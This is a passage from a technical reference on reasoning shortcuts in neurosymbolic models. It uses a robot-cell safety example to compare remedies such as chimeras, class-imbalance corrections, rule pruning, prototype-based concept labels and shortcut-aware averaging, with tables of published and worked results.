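It is also unclear whether training excluded all real violations. Ascárate and colleagues describe chimeras made only from normal samples, but their published algorithm trains the concept network on the whole training set. They derived the VidOR rules from statistics of that set. For the simple rules, 8.5% to 24.6% of the training videos that met the "if" part broke the rule, so the concept network's features may already have reflected combinations that break the rules.

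### What chimeras do about reasoning shortcuts

Ascárate and colleagues say that chimera training prevents shortcuts, but they use the word differently, to mean an operator network that recognises the whole rule from the general look of an image instead of combining its two operands. Their concept labels already fix the meanings of the concepts on the training data, so their results don't show that chimeras remove reasoning shortcuts from a model trained on output labels alone. Without concept labels, the method couldn't compute the targets for its chimeras.

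Even with concept labels, an operator network trained on chimeras may miss real violations. Both positions receive features of a whole image, so the features in the arm's position also contain information about the guard. In every normal frame with an open guard, the arm is still, so the network can learn to treat an open guard in the arm's position as a sign that the arm is still. This gives the correct target for every chimera, because each half of a chimera is a normal frame. But in a real violation, the frame in the arm's position shows an open guard, so the network may classify the arm as still when it is moving.

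Chimeras built from whole-image features don't rule out any of the four remappings counted earlier that read the normal combinations correctly, including the three that miss the violation. From the chimeras, the network learns the truth table of "if … then", which a model with a fixed rule has from the start, but not what a moving arm looks like in the same picture as an open guard. The experiments suggest that networks often generalise to such pictures anyway, though the training doesn't force them to.

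With separate processing, the arm's features come only from the arm's part of the image. The guard cannot influence them, so a chimera of the two frames gives the operator network nearly the same input as a real violation would. But if concept labels are also available, a fixed rule would flag the violation too. Chimeras are therefore most useful when the concept predictions are too unreliable for a fixed rule, as on VidOR.

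The same idea could help a builder who has the power log and the loading scans from the previous section but no concept labels. With a fixed camera, the builder could paste the guard's part of a loading frame into a frame with a moving arm and label the result "violation". For a joint network trained with both records, this reduces the number of remappings that fit from eight to two, and neither misses the violation. The builder should also paste together normal combinations, because otherwise the network could learn to detect the edges of the pasted area. This variant extrapolates from the method of Ascárate and colleagues, who did not test it.

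### When the data contain a few violations

With a few labelled violations in the training data, the all-normal solution no longer fits perfectly, but ignoring the violations hardly raises the average loss, as the second section showed. Research on class imbalance explains which concepts a model will learn badly as a result. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, studied tasks in which one network reads several inputs of the same kind and the only label given in training is computed from all of them. The second section's example with the larger of two digits comes from a later version of this work.

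In that example, the rule makes some digits harder to learn than others even if all ten are equally frequent. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 gets only 1% of the labels wrong, while one that reads every 9 as an 8 gets 19% wrong. A low label error is therefore much better evidence that the network can read a 9 than that it can read a 0.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth turned this into a bound for each class. Let H(i, i′) be the probability that the network reads an i as an i′, and let r(i) be the share of inputs whose true value is i. For two inputs, the label error is

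L = Σ r(i) r(j) H(i, i′) H(j, j′),

summed over all cases in which the predicted pair (i′, j′) has a different label from the true pair (i, j). To get the bound for a class k, they search for the values of H that make its error, 1 − H(k, k), as large as possible while keeping L at the observed level. The probabilities for each true value must also add up to 1.

When the digits are equally frequent, the bound is loosest for 0 and tightest for 9, and a trained network's accuracy followed the same pattern. When the ten labels are equally frequent instead, about 32% of the digits are 0 and only 5% are 9, and 0 becomes the easiest digit to learn.

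*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) compares these bounds with the earlier result for k-unambiguous rules from the third section. The new bounds treat each class separately and do not need the rule to be k-unambiguous. If the rule is k-unambiguous, a relaxed version of the bounds for two inputs limits the overall concept error to √(c(c − 1)L), where c is the number of classes. For ten digits and a label error L of one in a million, the limit is 0.95%, compared with 9% from the simpler argument in that section.

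The theory doesn't directly cover the robot cell, because the arm and the guard are different kinds of input and their states are related, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the guard is open in 30% of the images and one image in 10,000 shows a violation. A model that reads the arm correctly but reports every guard as closed gets 99.99% of the labels right, even though it misreads the guard in 30% of the images. These errors rarely affect the label because it depends on the guard only when the arm is moving, and the guard is almost always closed then.

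### Correcting the proportions

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth propose two remedies that push the share of predictions in each class towards that class's true share. Marconato and colleagues identify this as a common idea in research on imbalanced data.

The true shares are usually unknown, because the training data don't label the individual inputs. If the inputs are independent draws, one can estimate the shares from the frequencies of the output labels. In the example with the larger digit, the label is 0 only if both digits are 0, so the share of zeros is the square root of the share of labels that are 0. The full method fits all ten shares at once.

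The training-time remedy trains the network on pseudo-labels, one for each input in a batch. It chooses pseudo-labels that stay close to the network's current predictions, agree with the output labels under the rule and occur in roughly the right proportions. Choosing them is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The other remedy, CAROT, shifts the predicted probabilities of a whole batch of test inputs towards the same proportions, without changing training.

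The table shows the accuracy of the individual readings, averaged over three runs. An imbalance ratio of 50 means the most frequent class is about 50 times as common as the rarest. In the photograph task, the label is the narrowest category that contains the objects in both pictures.

| Task | Imbalance ratio | Semantic Loss | Training-time remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of three digits | none | 84.2% | 96.1% |
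| Largest of three digits | 50 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Largest of five digits | none | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Largest of five digits | 50 | 55.7% | 63.7% |
| Category of two photographs | none | 69.8% | 80.2% |
| Category of two photographs | 50 | 74.7% | 83.4% |

The improvements on the photographs are large and consistent. Those on the digits are less certain, because some results have a standard deviation of more than ten points. When each example had five digits and all digits were equally frequent, the remedy made no difference on average. All five digits are 0 in only one example in 100,000, so a training set of 3,000 examples almost certainly contains no label of 0. CAROT changed the accuracy of the Semantic Loss models by less than four points in every test. A method designed for imbalance in ordinary partially labelled data sometimes reduced accuracy, for example from 67.9% to 48.2% on photographs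 with an imbalance ratio of 5.

In a safety application, the main difficulty is estimating the shares. Workers open the guard because the arm is still, so an open guard and a moving arm are far from independent. Suppose the arm moves 40% of the time, the guard is open 30% of the time, and one image in 10,000 shows a violation. A builder who assumed independence would estimate the share of open guards as 0.0001 / 0.4, or 0.025%. Training towards this estimate would teach the network to report almost every guard as closed. A work schedule or the loading scans would give a better estimate.

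Correcting predictions at test time also risks changing correct ones. If a guard jams open for an hour, a correction that expects 30% of guards to be open will push many correct readings towards "closed". Wang, Tsamoura and Roth warn that the proportions in the test data may differ from the estimate, so CAROT lets the developer choose how strongly to enforce the estimated proportions.

### Using rules to make up for missing examples

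De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) found in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* that when examples are scarce, adding more rules to the training objective can be worse than adding none. Their models use the steps recorded so far to predict how an unfinished case, such as a hospital stay, will turn out. The researchers extracted rules about the order of steps, waiting times and attributes of the case, and trained Logic Tensor Networks to satisfy both the rules and the known outcomes.

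The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five runs, for models built on an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences. BPIC2012 and BPIC2017 are public logs from a yearly process-mining competition.

| Log | Outcomes only | All rules added | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| BPIC2012 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| BPIC2017 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
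| Traffic fines | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

In the first stage of their method, which lasts five epochs (passes through the training data), the known outcomes have a weight of 0.8 and the rules only 0.2. The model therefore learns to predict outcomes before the rules can dominate. The method then scores each rule on separate validation data by

g = s̄ × exp(−λ × Var(s)),

where s is the degree to which a case satisfies the rule, s̄ is its average over the cases, and λ sets the penalty for variation. It drops the rules with low scores and trains for another 50 epochs with the rest.

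De Santis and colleagues attribute the collapse to vacuous satisfaction, in which the model satisfies the rules without learning anything useful. They did not measure which part of each rule the model satisfied, and the mechanism probably differs from the one in the robot cell. Under one of their example rules, an elderly patient who waits more than two hours for antibiotics after surgery will have complications. The age and waiting time come from the records, so the model can't satisfy the rule by treating them as false, but it can do so by predicting complications for everyone. On the sepsis log, accuracy with all the rules was 21%, far below what guessing between two outcomes would achieve. This would fit a model that gives nearly every case the outcome the rules favour.

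The pruning step would not detect a rule that is satisfied only because its condition is never met. If a robot-cell model never predicts a moving arm, every image satisfies M → G completely, so the average is 1, the variance is 0 and the rule gets the highest possible score. The method therefore depends on outcome labels that contradict this solution, and a log without violations contains no such labels. The experiments also don't show whether weighting or pruning matters more, because the models with all the rules used neither.

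De Santis and colleagues also tested the method on scarce examples. Only 4% of the sepsis training cases complied with the rules, compared with 32.3% of an enriched test set. The two-stage model scored 90.0 and an ordinary LSTM scored 73.3. This result is less relevant to detecting violations than it looks, because the rare cases were the compliant ones. The researchers also enriched the test set with cases in which the rules agreed with the true outcome, which favours a model trained on those rules.

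Gaikwad and colleagues, whose anomaly detector the second section described, also worked with rare but permitted cases. Their method beat the plain autoencoder on seven of eight synthetic logs and two of three real ones. With ten rare permitted traces, the F1 score on one synthetic log rose from 0.27 to 0.57. More traces didn't reliably increase the advantage. On a log of research papers, the method scored 0.58 with ten traces and 0.55 with 300. On the synthetic log with the most varied sequences, fine-tuning usually made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a loss of generalisation.

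The method improved detection on most logs. On the synthetic logs, the gain came from recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector finds, while precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell slightly. Fewer false alarms on rare legitimate cases should have raised precision, so the results don't confirm that the method improved detection that way.

### Learning the rules from incident reports

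Sometimes violations are recorded only in written reports. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns rules for airport runways from such reports, without starting from a known rule. It combines reports of accidents and incidents with images of routine traffic, which may come from other airports and dates.

Experts first fix a vocabulary of 13 terms, such as "landing on a runway" or "crossing a runway". A language model extracts facts in this vocabulary from each report, and a model that handles both images and text does the same for the routine scenes. An inductive logic programming system then searches for logical rules that fit the incidents but none of the routine scenes. One learned rule flags a collision risk when one aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing.

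The extracted facts contain errors, so the system filters them in stages:

1. It checks each extraction for consistency, retries up to three times and discards those that still fail.
2. It pairs each report with a routine scene and discards the pair if no rule can separate the two.
3. It adds the remaining pairs one at a time and keeps a pair only if some set of rules still classifies all the accepted examples correctly. If no such set exists, it first tries removing individual examples from the new pair.
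4. It drops any final rule that covers less than 20% as many incidents as the rule with the widest coverage.

With 300 reports, the system learned 15 rules and reached an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules written directly by the language model GPT-4o scored 70.4%, and a single run of the logic system without the consistency filters scored 50.8%. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so a current model might narrow the gap.

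The rules caught 16 of the 44 test violations (36.4%) with ten reports and 39 (88.6%) with 300. Precision stayed at or near 100% throughout, so the system raised hardly any false alarms even with few reports.

The test set was small, with 44 violations and 44 normal examples from 38 scenarios, ten of which the researchers had constructed. Even with no false alarms among 44 normal examples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, which would be far too high for a busy airport. The researchers also entered the facts of each test scenario by hand, so the score measures the quality of the rules, not whether a system could recognise the situations from a camera. The rules describe a single moment and can't express how a situation develops.

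The last filter is a particular concern for rare violations because it can drop the rules that cover them. If the widest rule covers 50 incidents, a rule for an unusual kind of incident must cover at least ten to be kept. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer proved that the rules left after pruning still flag none of the accepted routine scenes, but pruning can remove the only rule that covers some of the incidents. A builder who cares about the rarest violations could have an expert review the dropped rules instead of discarding them automatically.

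Entering the test facts by hand can expose errors that cancel each other out when a system learns both its facts and its rules from data, as in the joint reasoning shortcuts of the third section. For example, if the language model always wrote "crossing" for an aircraft that was holding on the runway, the logic system could learn a rule with the wrong term and still fit every report. That rule would fail on correctly entered facts.

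## Using a small number of concept labels well

A concept label gives the true value of one concept in one image, for example that the guard is open in a certain frame. The methods described so far had to infer such values from rules, machine records or the layout of the picture. Marconato and colleagues' overview therefore calls concept labels the most direct remedy. For each labelled frame, training adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the extractor assigns to the true value. A remapping that contradicts a label can no longer reach the best possible loss, so it is no longer a shortcut.

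However, a flexible extractor can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still misread the others. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, every possible combination must therefore be labelled, including the violations, which the camera may never have recorded.

### Labelling frames of the robot cell

Suppose someone labels both concepts in a few normal frames of the robot cell. The training data again contain all three normal combinations and no violation. The counts below use the same method and assumptions as before and are not published figures.

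| Labelled frames | Joint processing: remappings that fit | of which miss the violation | Separate processing: remappings that fit | of which miss the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 81 | 8 | 7 |
| Still and closed | 36 | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Still and open | 36 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Moving and closed | 36 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Still and closed, moving and closed | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Still and closed, still and open | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
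| Still and open, moving and closed | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

When separate networks process the guard and the arm, two labeled frames are enough if one shows a still arm behind an open guard and the other shows a moving arm behind a closed guard. Each network then has examples of both values it must tell apart, which leaves only the intended remapping. Two frames with a closed guard take as much work to label but still allow the guard network to output "closed" for everything.

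With joint processing, it doesn't matter which normal frames are labelled. Once any two normal combinations are labelled, the network can still map the remaining normal combination in three ways and the violation in four. This gives 12 remappings, nine of which hide the violation. Labelling all three normal combinations leaves the four remappings from the second section, three of which still hide it.

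The builder needs to label only the two values that an alarm requires, marking the arm as "moving" in one frame and the guard as "open" in the other. The other two values follow from the rule, since in a normal frame the arm must be still if the guard is open, and the guard must be closed if the arm is moving. Under either design, these two labels leave the same remappings as labelling both concepts in each frame.

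### Labels that are sufficient only on paper

These counts assume that training reaches the optimum. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) show experimentally how far short of it training can fall. They labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training data for MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with only 16 digit pairs.

By the count, that should be enough. The training pairs include 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, so reading the 4 correctly determines the 6 and the 8, which determine the 0 and the 2. The 9 determines the odd digits in the same way. Yet the concept F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.22 for the Semantic Loss, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.01 for DeepProbLog.

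Logic Tensor Networks read 26% of the digits correctly. A model that recognised only the 4s and 9s would do about as well, since these make up a quarter of the digits in the training pairs. DeepProbLog read 1% correctly, so it had not learned the labelled digits. These models had evidently failed to fit their training data, so their low scores are weak evidence about shortcuts. Adding entropy maximisation raised the score to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.31 for the Semantic Loss.

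A few labels can also lose their influence as the unlabelled data grow. On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained an ordinary DeepProbLog model with a fixed set of labelled frames, and its concept score fell as they added unlabelled ones. The only error signal on an unlabelled frame comes from the rules, so each one can push the network towards a shortcut.

### Prototype-based grounding

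Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method gives each label influence over the unlabelled images as well. It uses prototypes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image, and a prototype is the average embedding of a few labelled examples of a concept. Applied to the guard, the method has three steps:

1. A network f turns each image x of the guard into an embedding z = f(x).
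2. The average embedding of the images labelled "open" becomes the prototype m_open, and the average for "closed" becomes m_closed.
3. The probability of each value v depends on how close the embedding is to that value's prototype:

p(v | x) = exp(−‖z − m_v‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_w‖²), summed over all values w.

Suppose embeddings have one dimension (real ones have dozens or hundreds), with the prototype for "open" at 0 and the one for "closed" at 2. An image with its embedding at 0.5 has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from the two prototypes, so the probability of "open" is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The inference layer then uses this probability like any other extractor output.

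Training combines two losses. For the first, the method repeatedly draws two sets of labelled images of each value. It forms the prototypes from one set, and the network must assign the images in the other to the right prototype. The second is the usual neurosymbolic loss on the images without concept labels. The method recomputes the prototypes as the network changes during training.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved a formula for how the neurosymbolic loss L acts on an embedding. Its gradient is

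2 Σ (∂L/∂p_v) p_v (m_v − m̄), summed over the values v,

where m̄ is the average of the prototypes, weighted by their current probabilities. A distant prototype has a p_v close to zero and hardly affects the update. The rule therefore acts mainly through the values that the image already resembles.

They contrast this with a standard network, but the difference is in where the vectors come from, not in the formula. A prototype is always an average of labelled images, whereas ordinary training can move the weights wherever the loss is lower. Multiplying out the squared distances turns the expression for p into an ordinary output layer with weights 2m_v and offsets −‖m_v‖², and the gradient of any such layer has the same form.

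A second result assumes that all the images of one concept value lie nearest to the same prototype, possibly the wrong one, and that different values lie nearest to different prototypes. Under this assumption, labelling one image of a value leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every image of that value.

The assumption is strong. Even without any labels, it rules out a guard network in the robot cell that always outputs "closed". The third section showed that separate processing and a one-to-one mapping together leave only the intended remapping, again without labels. So in this example the theorem assumes the main danger is absent, and the open question is whether training produces such clusters. The first loss encourages them, because the network cannot assign the labelled open and closed guards correctly if their prototypes coincide.

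Andolfi and Giunchiglia also state that their design in effect processes each concept separately, because each concept has its own network. This is true only if each network also receives its own part of the image. The arm can still influence the output of a guard network that receives the whole frame, so the builder of a robot cell has to crop the frame first.

### Results with 10, 9 and 126 labelled images

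The table shows concept F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs. In the "pre-training" comparison, an ordinary extractor first learned from the same labelled images and, for the first two tasks, from more than 150 altered copies of them.

| Task and model | Labelled images | No concept labels | Pre-training | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
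| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 10 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 10 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 9 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 9 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image of each digit was enough to recover nearly all the digits. Part of the benefit may come from using the labels throughout training instead of only at the start. When the researchers retrained an ordinary extractor on the labelled images before every pass through the data, it reached 0.94 with the Semantic Loss and 0.81 with DeepProbLog, but only 0.19 with Logic Tensor Networks.

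The prototypes also lowered the Semantic Loss model's F1 score for the sums from 0.99 to 0.74. A builder who chose between the two versions by that score would keep the one without prototypes, even though it gets nearly every digit wrong.

In Kand-Logic, a model must decide whether three pictures share a pattern in the shapes or colours of their figures. Pre-training recovered these concepts almost as well as the prototypes did, but the prototypes improved the final answers, raising the share of correct answers from 81% to 99% with DeepProbLog.

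The result on real driving scenes is much weaker. Each of the 126 frames had labels for all 21 concepts, 2,646 labels in total, but the concept score was only 0.16 (standard deviation 0.15). Accuracy on the driving actions fell from about 76% to 63%. The clearest improvement was in concept collapse, the share of possible concept readings that the model never gives, which dropped from 0.82 to 0.35. In their comparison of remedies, Marconato and colleagues likewise list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as removing all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple objects, but not on BDD-OIA.

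Some of the difficulty comes from the BDD-OIA labels, because the annotators recorded why the car acted, not everything in the picture. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. Only one has the pedestrian label, because in the other the car stopped for a red light. An extractor cannot form a clean cluster of pedestrians from such labels.

### Replacing the task-specific loss

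*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) proposed Soft-PNet, which keeps the prototypes but changes how the rules enter training. Normally the developer has to express each task's rules as a differentiable loss. Soft-PNet instead stores a cache of concept vectors that satisfy the rules, and any solver can produce this cache in advance.

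For each training example, the method selects several vectors from the cache that yield the correct label. It weights them by how well they match the prototypes and trains the network towards their weighted average. It also keeps trying replacements, such as another pair of digits with the same sum.

Suppose a frame of the robot cell shows a moving arm behind a closed guard, and the half-trained extractor outputs 0.9 for "moving" and 0.6 for "open". The label "normal" permits three combinations:

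| Combination | Match with the prototypes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, closed | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Still, open | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Still, closed | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.09 |

The new training targets are 0.78 for "moving" and 0.87 for "closed". They correct the guard's reading from 0.4 to 0.87 but slightly lower the arm's reading, which was already correct. A temperature setting can sharpen these weights.

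When the temperature is 1 and the cache holds every permitted combination, this loss has the same gradient as the Semantic Loss, as differentiating both shows. The cache therefore adds no information about what the concepts look like. That information comes from the labelled images, as in the earlier method.

Like the rule penalty in the second section, Soft-PNet trains the model to misread unnoticed violations. Suppose a frame shows a moving arm and an open guard but is mislabeled "normal". If the extractor correctly outputs 0.9 for both concepts, the same calculation gives each a target of 0.47.

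Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with a similar search without prototypes and with the earlier prototype method, using the Semantic Loss. Each prototype model had one labelled example per concept value. The task in Visual Sudoku is to decide whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid.

| Task | Concept accuracy, search without prototypes | Concept accuracy, earlier prototype method | Concept accuracy, Soft-PNet | Seconds per training pass, earlier method and Soft-PNet |
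|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% | 70.2 and 60.2 |
| Visual Sudoku | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 43.4 and 21.5 |
| Kand-Logic | not tested | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.8 and 76.5 |

Soft-PNet's savings in time and engineering are clearer than any gain in accuracy. The only large difference in accuracy is on MNIST-EvenOdd. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% there for the earlier method, which is higher than Soft-PNet's result. In the rerun, the earlier method's accuracy varied by 17 points between training runs, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that fell into shortcuts. Someone building a system with one label per value should therefore train it several times before trusting the result.

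The researchers also tested the method on Visual Sudoku with parts removed one at a time. Without the prototypes, the F1 score for board validity fell from 88.5% to 32.0%. Keeping only one candidate vector per example was worse, with a score of 2.7%, although the researchers describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change. Removing the search for replacements made almost no difference. They have not yet tested the method on BDD-OIA, and they acknowledge that a poor sample of solutions in the cache would limit concept quality.

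### Prototypes for rare values

An open guard may itself be rare, even if it is harmless while the arm is still. Prototypes help in two ways. First, the loss on labelled images draws the same number of examples from each value, so "open" counts as much as "closed" even if the guard is open in only one frame in 1,000. Second, a prototype layer has no free offset, whereas an ordinary output layer can raise its offset for the common value until it outputs "closed" almost everywhere. The network can still favour the common value by moving the embeddings, though.

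But a prototype needs at least one example. For a value without labels, Andolfi and Giunchiglia place a stand-in prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones. This requires at least two labelled values of the same concept, so it cannot work for a yes-or-no concept such as the guard. Accuracy also drops where the method does apply. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one value unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

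Random sampling is a poor way to find the missing example. In the BDD-OIA training set, only 116 of 16,080 frames are labeled as showing a person as an obstacle, so a random sample of 126 frames would have a 40% chance of containing none. Andolfi and Giunchiglia avoided this by selecting at least six positive frames for every concept, which they could do because the dataset was already labeled.

Even with a labelled example, a rare instance can fall outside its cluster. Suppose all the labelled open guards come from loading, when the guard is wide open. During a violation, the guard might be open by only a hand's width, and its embedding might be at 1.3 on the scale used above. The squared distances are then 1.69 to "open" and 0.49 to "closed", so the probability of "open" is only 0.23. The probability of a violation can't exceed 0.23 either, even if the model assigns a probability of 1 to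 the arm moving.

More unusual images can produce more confident errors. An embedding at 5, far from both prototypes, gets a probability of nearly 1 for "closed" because the formula compares the two distances but doesn't account for their size. A builder can reduce this risk by also checking the distance to the nearest prototype and sending unusually distant frames to a person. If the guard has several distinct appearances, it may be better to give "ajar" and "wide open" their own prototypes and have the rule treat both as open, because a single prototype that averages them could lie closer to a closed guard than either of them should. The experiments above don't include either adjustment.

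Marconato and colleagues mention the more basic limit that some concepts have no clear visual form and don't cluster at all. A concept such as "safe to proceed" probably doesn't cluster, though "guard open" does.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model connects images with text, so a builder could ask it whether the guard in each frame is open and use the answers as concept labels. Marconato and colleagues expect such models' broad training to help with elementary concepts such as colour and shape. But they warn, citing mostly studies from 2025, that the models can get basic concepts wrong.

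Two studies from 2026 support the warning, at least for the models they tested. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) found that systems relying on such labels alone predicted concepts less accurately than their own method, which used expert labels for as little as 1% of the data. Their method uses the vision-language model only to compute embeddings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then extends the expert labels to images with similar embeddings, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the labelled images. This suits rare values better than the prototype formula, which can be most confident far from any example. However, they tested the method with a learned linear output layer, not with fixed rules.

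The other study, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026), explains which labelling errors do harm. Random mistakes can cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as when the labelling model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, teach the extractor the wrong concept. Accuracy on the final task doesn't reveal the problem, because even random, meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions when the output layer is learned.

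In the robot cell, a labelling model that gets 10% of guards wrong at random may do little damage, given enough frames. A model whose only mistake is to label an open guard "closed" when the arm is moving behind it would hide every violation, even though it might be wrong in just one frame in 10,000.

Both studies used older or specialised models, such as CLIP (2021) and DINOv3, so they don't establish how accurately the general-purpose models of late 2026 would label concepts. These may be considerably better, and a builder can test them directly. If a model correctly labels all 59 frames in a varied sample of open guards, its true miss rate on such frames is below 5% with 95% confidence.

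When a value is rare, even a good model can be wrong most of the times it predicts that value. Suppose the guard is open in one frame in 1,000, and the model detects 90% of open guards and mistakes 1% of closed ones for open. Out of 10,000 frames, it labels about 109 as open, but only nine of those are. A prototype averaged from all 109 would mainly represent closed guards. But a person could check the 109 frames in a few minutes and find nine of the ten open guards without looking at the other 9,891 frames, so the model is more useful for finding candidates for a person to check than for labelling frames itself.

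Another risk is that labels from a different factory may not transfer to the builder's own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the concept error on the builder's images is at most the error on the other factory's images plus a term for how much the two sets differ. The builder can estimate this term by training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the limit is loose.

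### What to label first

The counts and experiments above suggest the following order for a builder with a small budget. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. For each rule, list the concept values that together raise the alarm, such as "moving" and "open". Begin with the concepts whose confusion would do the most harm.
2. Enter the planned labels into a solver, as the third section described, and check whether any remaining remapping reads the violation as normal. Leave out labels that don't change the answer.
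3. Find frames with the rare values before labelling common ones. If the guard is open in one frame in 1,000, a builder who picks frames at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Loading scans, maintenance schedules or a vision-language model can find them sooner.
4. Choose frames that break coincidences. If a worker stands beside every labelled open guard, the network may learn to recognise the worker. Include different lighting and guards that are only ajar, and ask annotators to record what is visible, whether or not it affected the outcome.
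5. If the extractor processes the whole frame jointly, include the violation itself. The set-up mode from the second section provides real examples. Label their concepts as they appear, even though the mode permits the combination.
6. Set aside some of the confirmed rare frames for testing, then train the model several times from different starting points.
7. Spend what is left of the budget on frames that lie far from every prototype and on concepts about which a shortcut-aware model is uncertain.

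## Making a model report the concepts it cannot pin down

A builder may run out of money for labels while some concepts are still ambiguous. A shortcut-aware model shows which ones they are. Its prediction for a concept is confident if all the readings that fit the training data agree on the concept's value, and uncertain if they disagree. In the driving example, some readings that fit the labels treat pedestrians as red lights. When a person crosses the road, the model might therefore assign a probability of one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only", but still predict with certainty that the car must stop.

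Marconato and colleagues proposed this goal in their 2024 paper on BEARS, as an alternative to removing shortcuts. They required a method that matches confidence to ambiguity, preserves the model's label accuracy, and works without expensive concept labels. Making a model aware of its shortcuts does not remove them. A model that splits its probability between the pedestrian and the red light distinguishes them no better than one that always answers "red light". But an engineer who wants to reuse the extractor in an ambulance can see from the first model's output that neither concept is safe to reuse.

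### Averaging all the readings that fit

The robot cell shows what awareness could achieve in the ideal case. With separate processing and no violations in the data, eight remappings fit the data, and only the intended one flags a moving arm behind an open guard. Suppose a builder averaged the outputs of eight models, one for each remapping, with equal weight. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, not a published result.

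| Frame | Alarm probability, averaging whole readings | Average probability of "moving" | Average probability of "open" | Alarm probability, concepts treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, closed | 0 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 4/64 = 0.06 |
| Still, open | 0 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 6/64 = 0.09 |
| Moving, closed | 0 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 6/64 = 0.09 |
| Moving, open (violation) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 9/64 = 0.14 |

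All eight models label every normal frame "normal", so the average alarm probability on those frames is zero. On the violation, one of the eight raises the alarm, so the average is 0.125. The average therefore separates the violation from normal frames, even though the training data contained no violations. The usual alarm threshold of 0.5 would still miss it, so the builder would have to choose a much lower one, such as 0.05.

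In the last column, the builder keeps only the average probability of each concept and multiplies the two averages, which removes most of the separation between the violation and normal frames. The violation still has the highest score, but ordinary recognition errors could easily hide the difference between 0.14 and 0.09. The product also gives normal frames an alarm probability of up to 9%, so the model no longer fits its training labels.

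The averaged model detects combinations that were missing from its training data, whether or not a rule forbids them. In the second section's example, a weekly cleaning is allowed but missing from the data. Of the ten remappings that fit, two flag the cleaning and two flag the violation, so both get an alarm probability of 1/5 until the builder adds labelled cleaning frames.

### Why independent concepts prevent awareness

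Most neurosymbolic models make the independence assumption and multiply separate probabilities for the concepts. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) that such models can be shortcut-aware only in very limited cases. The last column of the table illustrates this problem.

The main example is the XOR task, where processing the digits separately leaves two readings that fit the labels: the correct one and the one that inverts both digits. Given a 0 and a 1, an aware model would assign probability 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0". An independent model can represent this uncertainty only by giving each digit a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. Multiplying these gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations. Two of them, "0, 0" and "1, 1", produce the wrong label, so the correct label gets a probability of only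 0.5. Training raises that probability by making the model highly confident in one of the two readings. In 20 runs, all the models learned the labels, but 11 inverted the digits.

The theorem extends this argument to other rules. An independent model that is uncertain about several concepts gives some probability to every combination of their values. It can predict the label with certainty only if all those combinations lead to the same label. The model can therefore be aware only if, for each training image, the readings that fit agree on the values of some concepts and include every combination of values for the others.

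The robot cell fails this test. Together, the eight remappings map each normal frame to any of the three normal combinations, but never to the fourth. With two yes-or-no concepts, a complete block contains one, two or four combinations, so three can't form one. The driving task has the same problem with red lights and pedestrians. An independent model that gives each a probability of 0.5 predicts "stop" with a probability of only 0.75. It could still be uncertain about the green light, since the driving rule doesn't include it.

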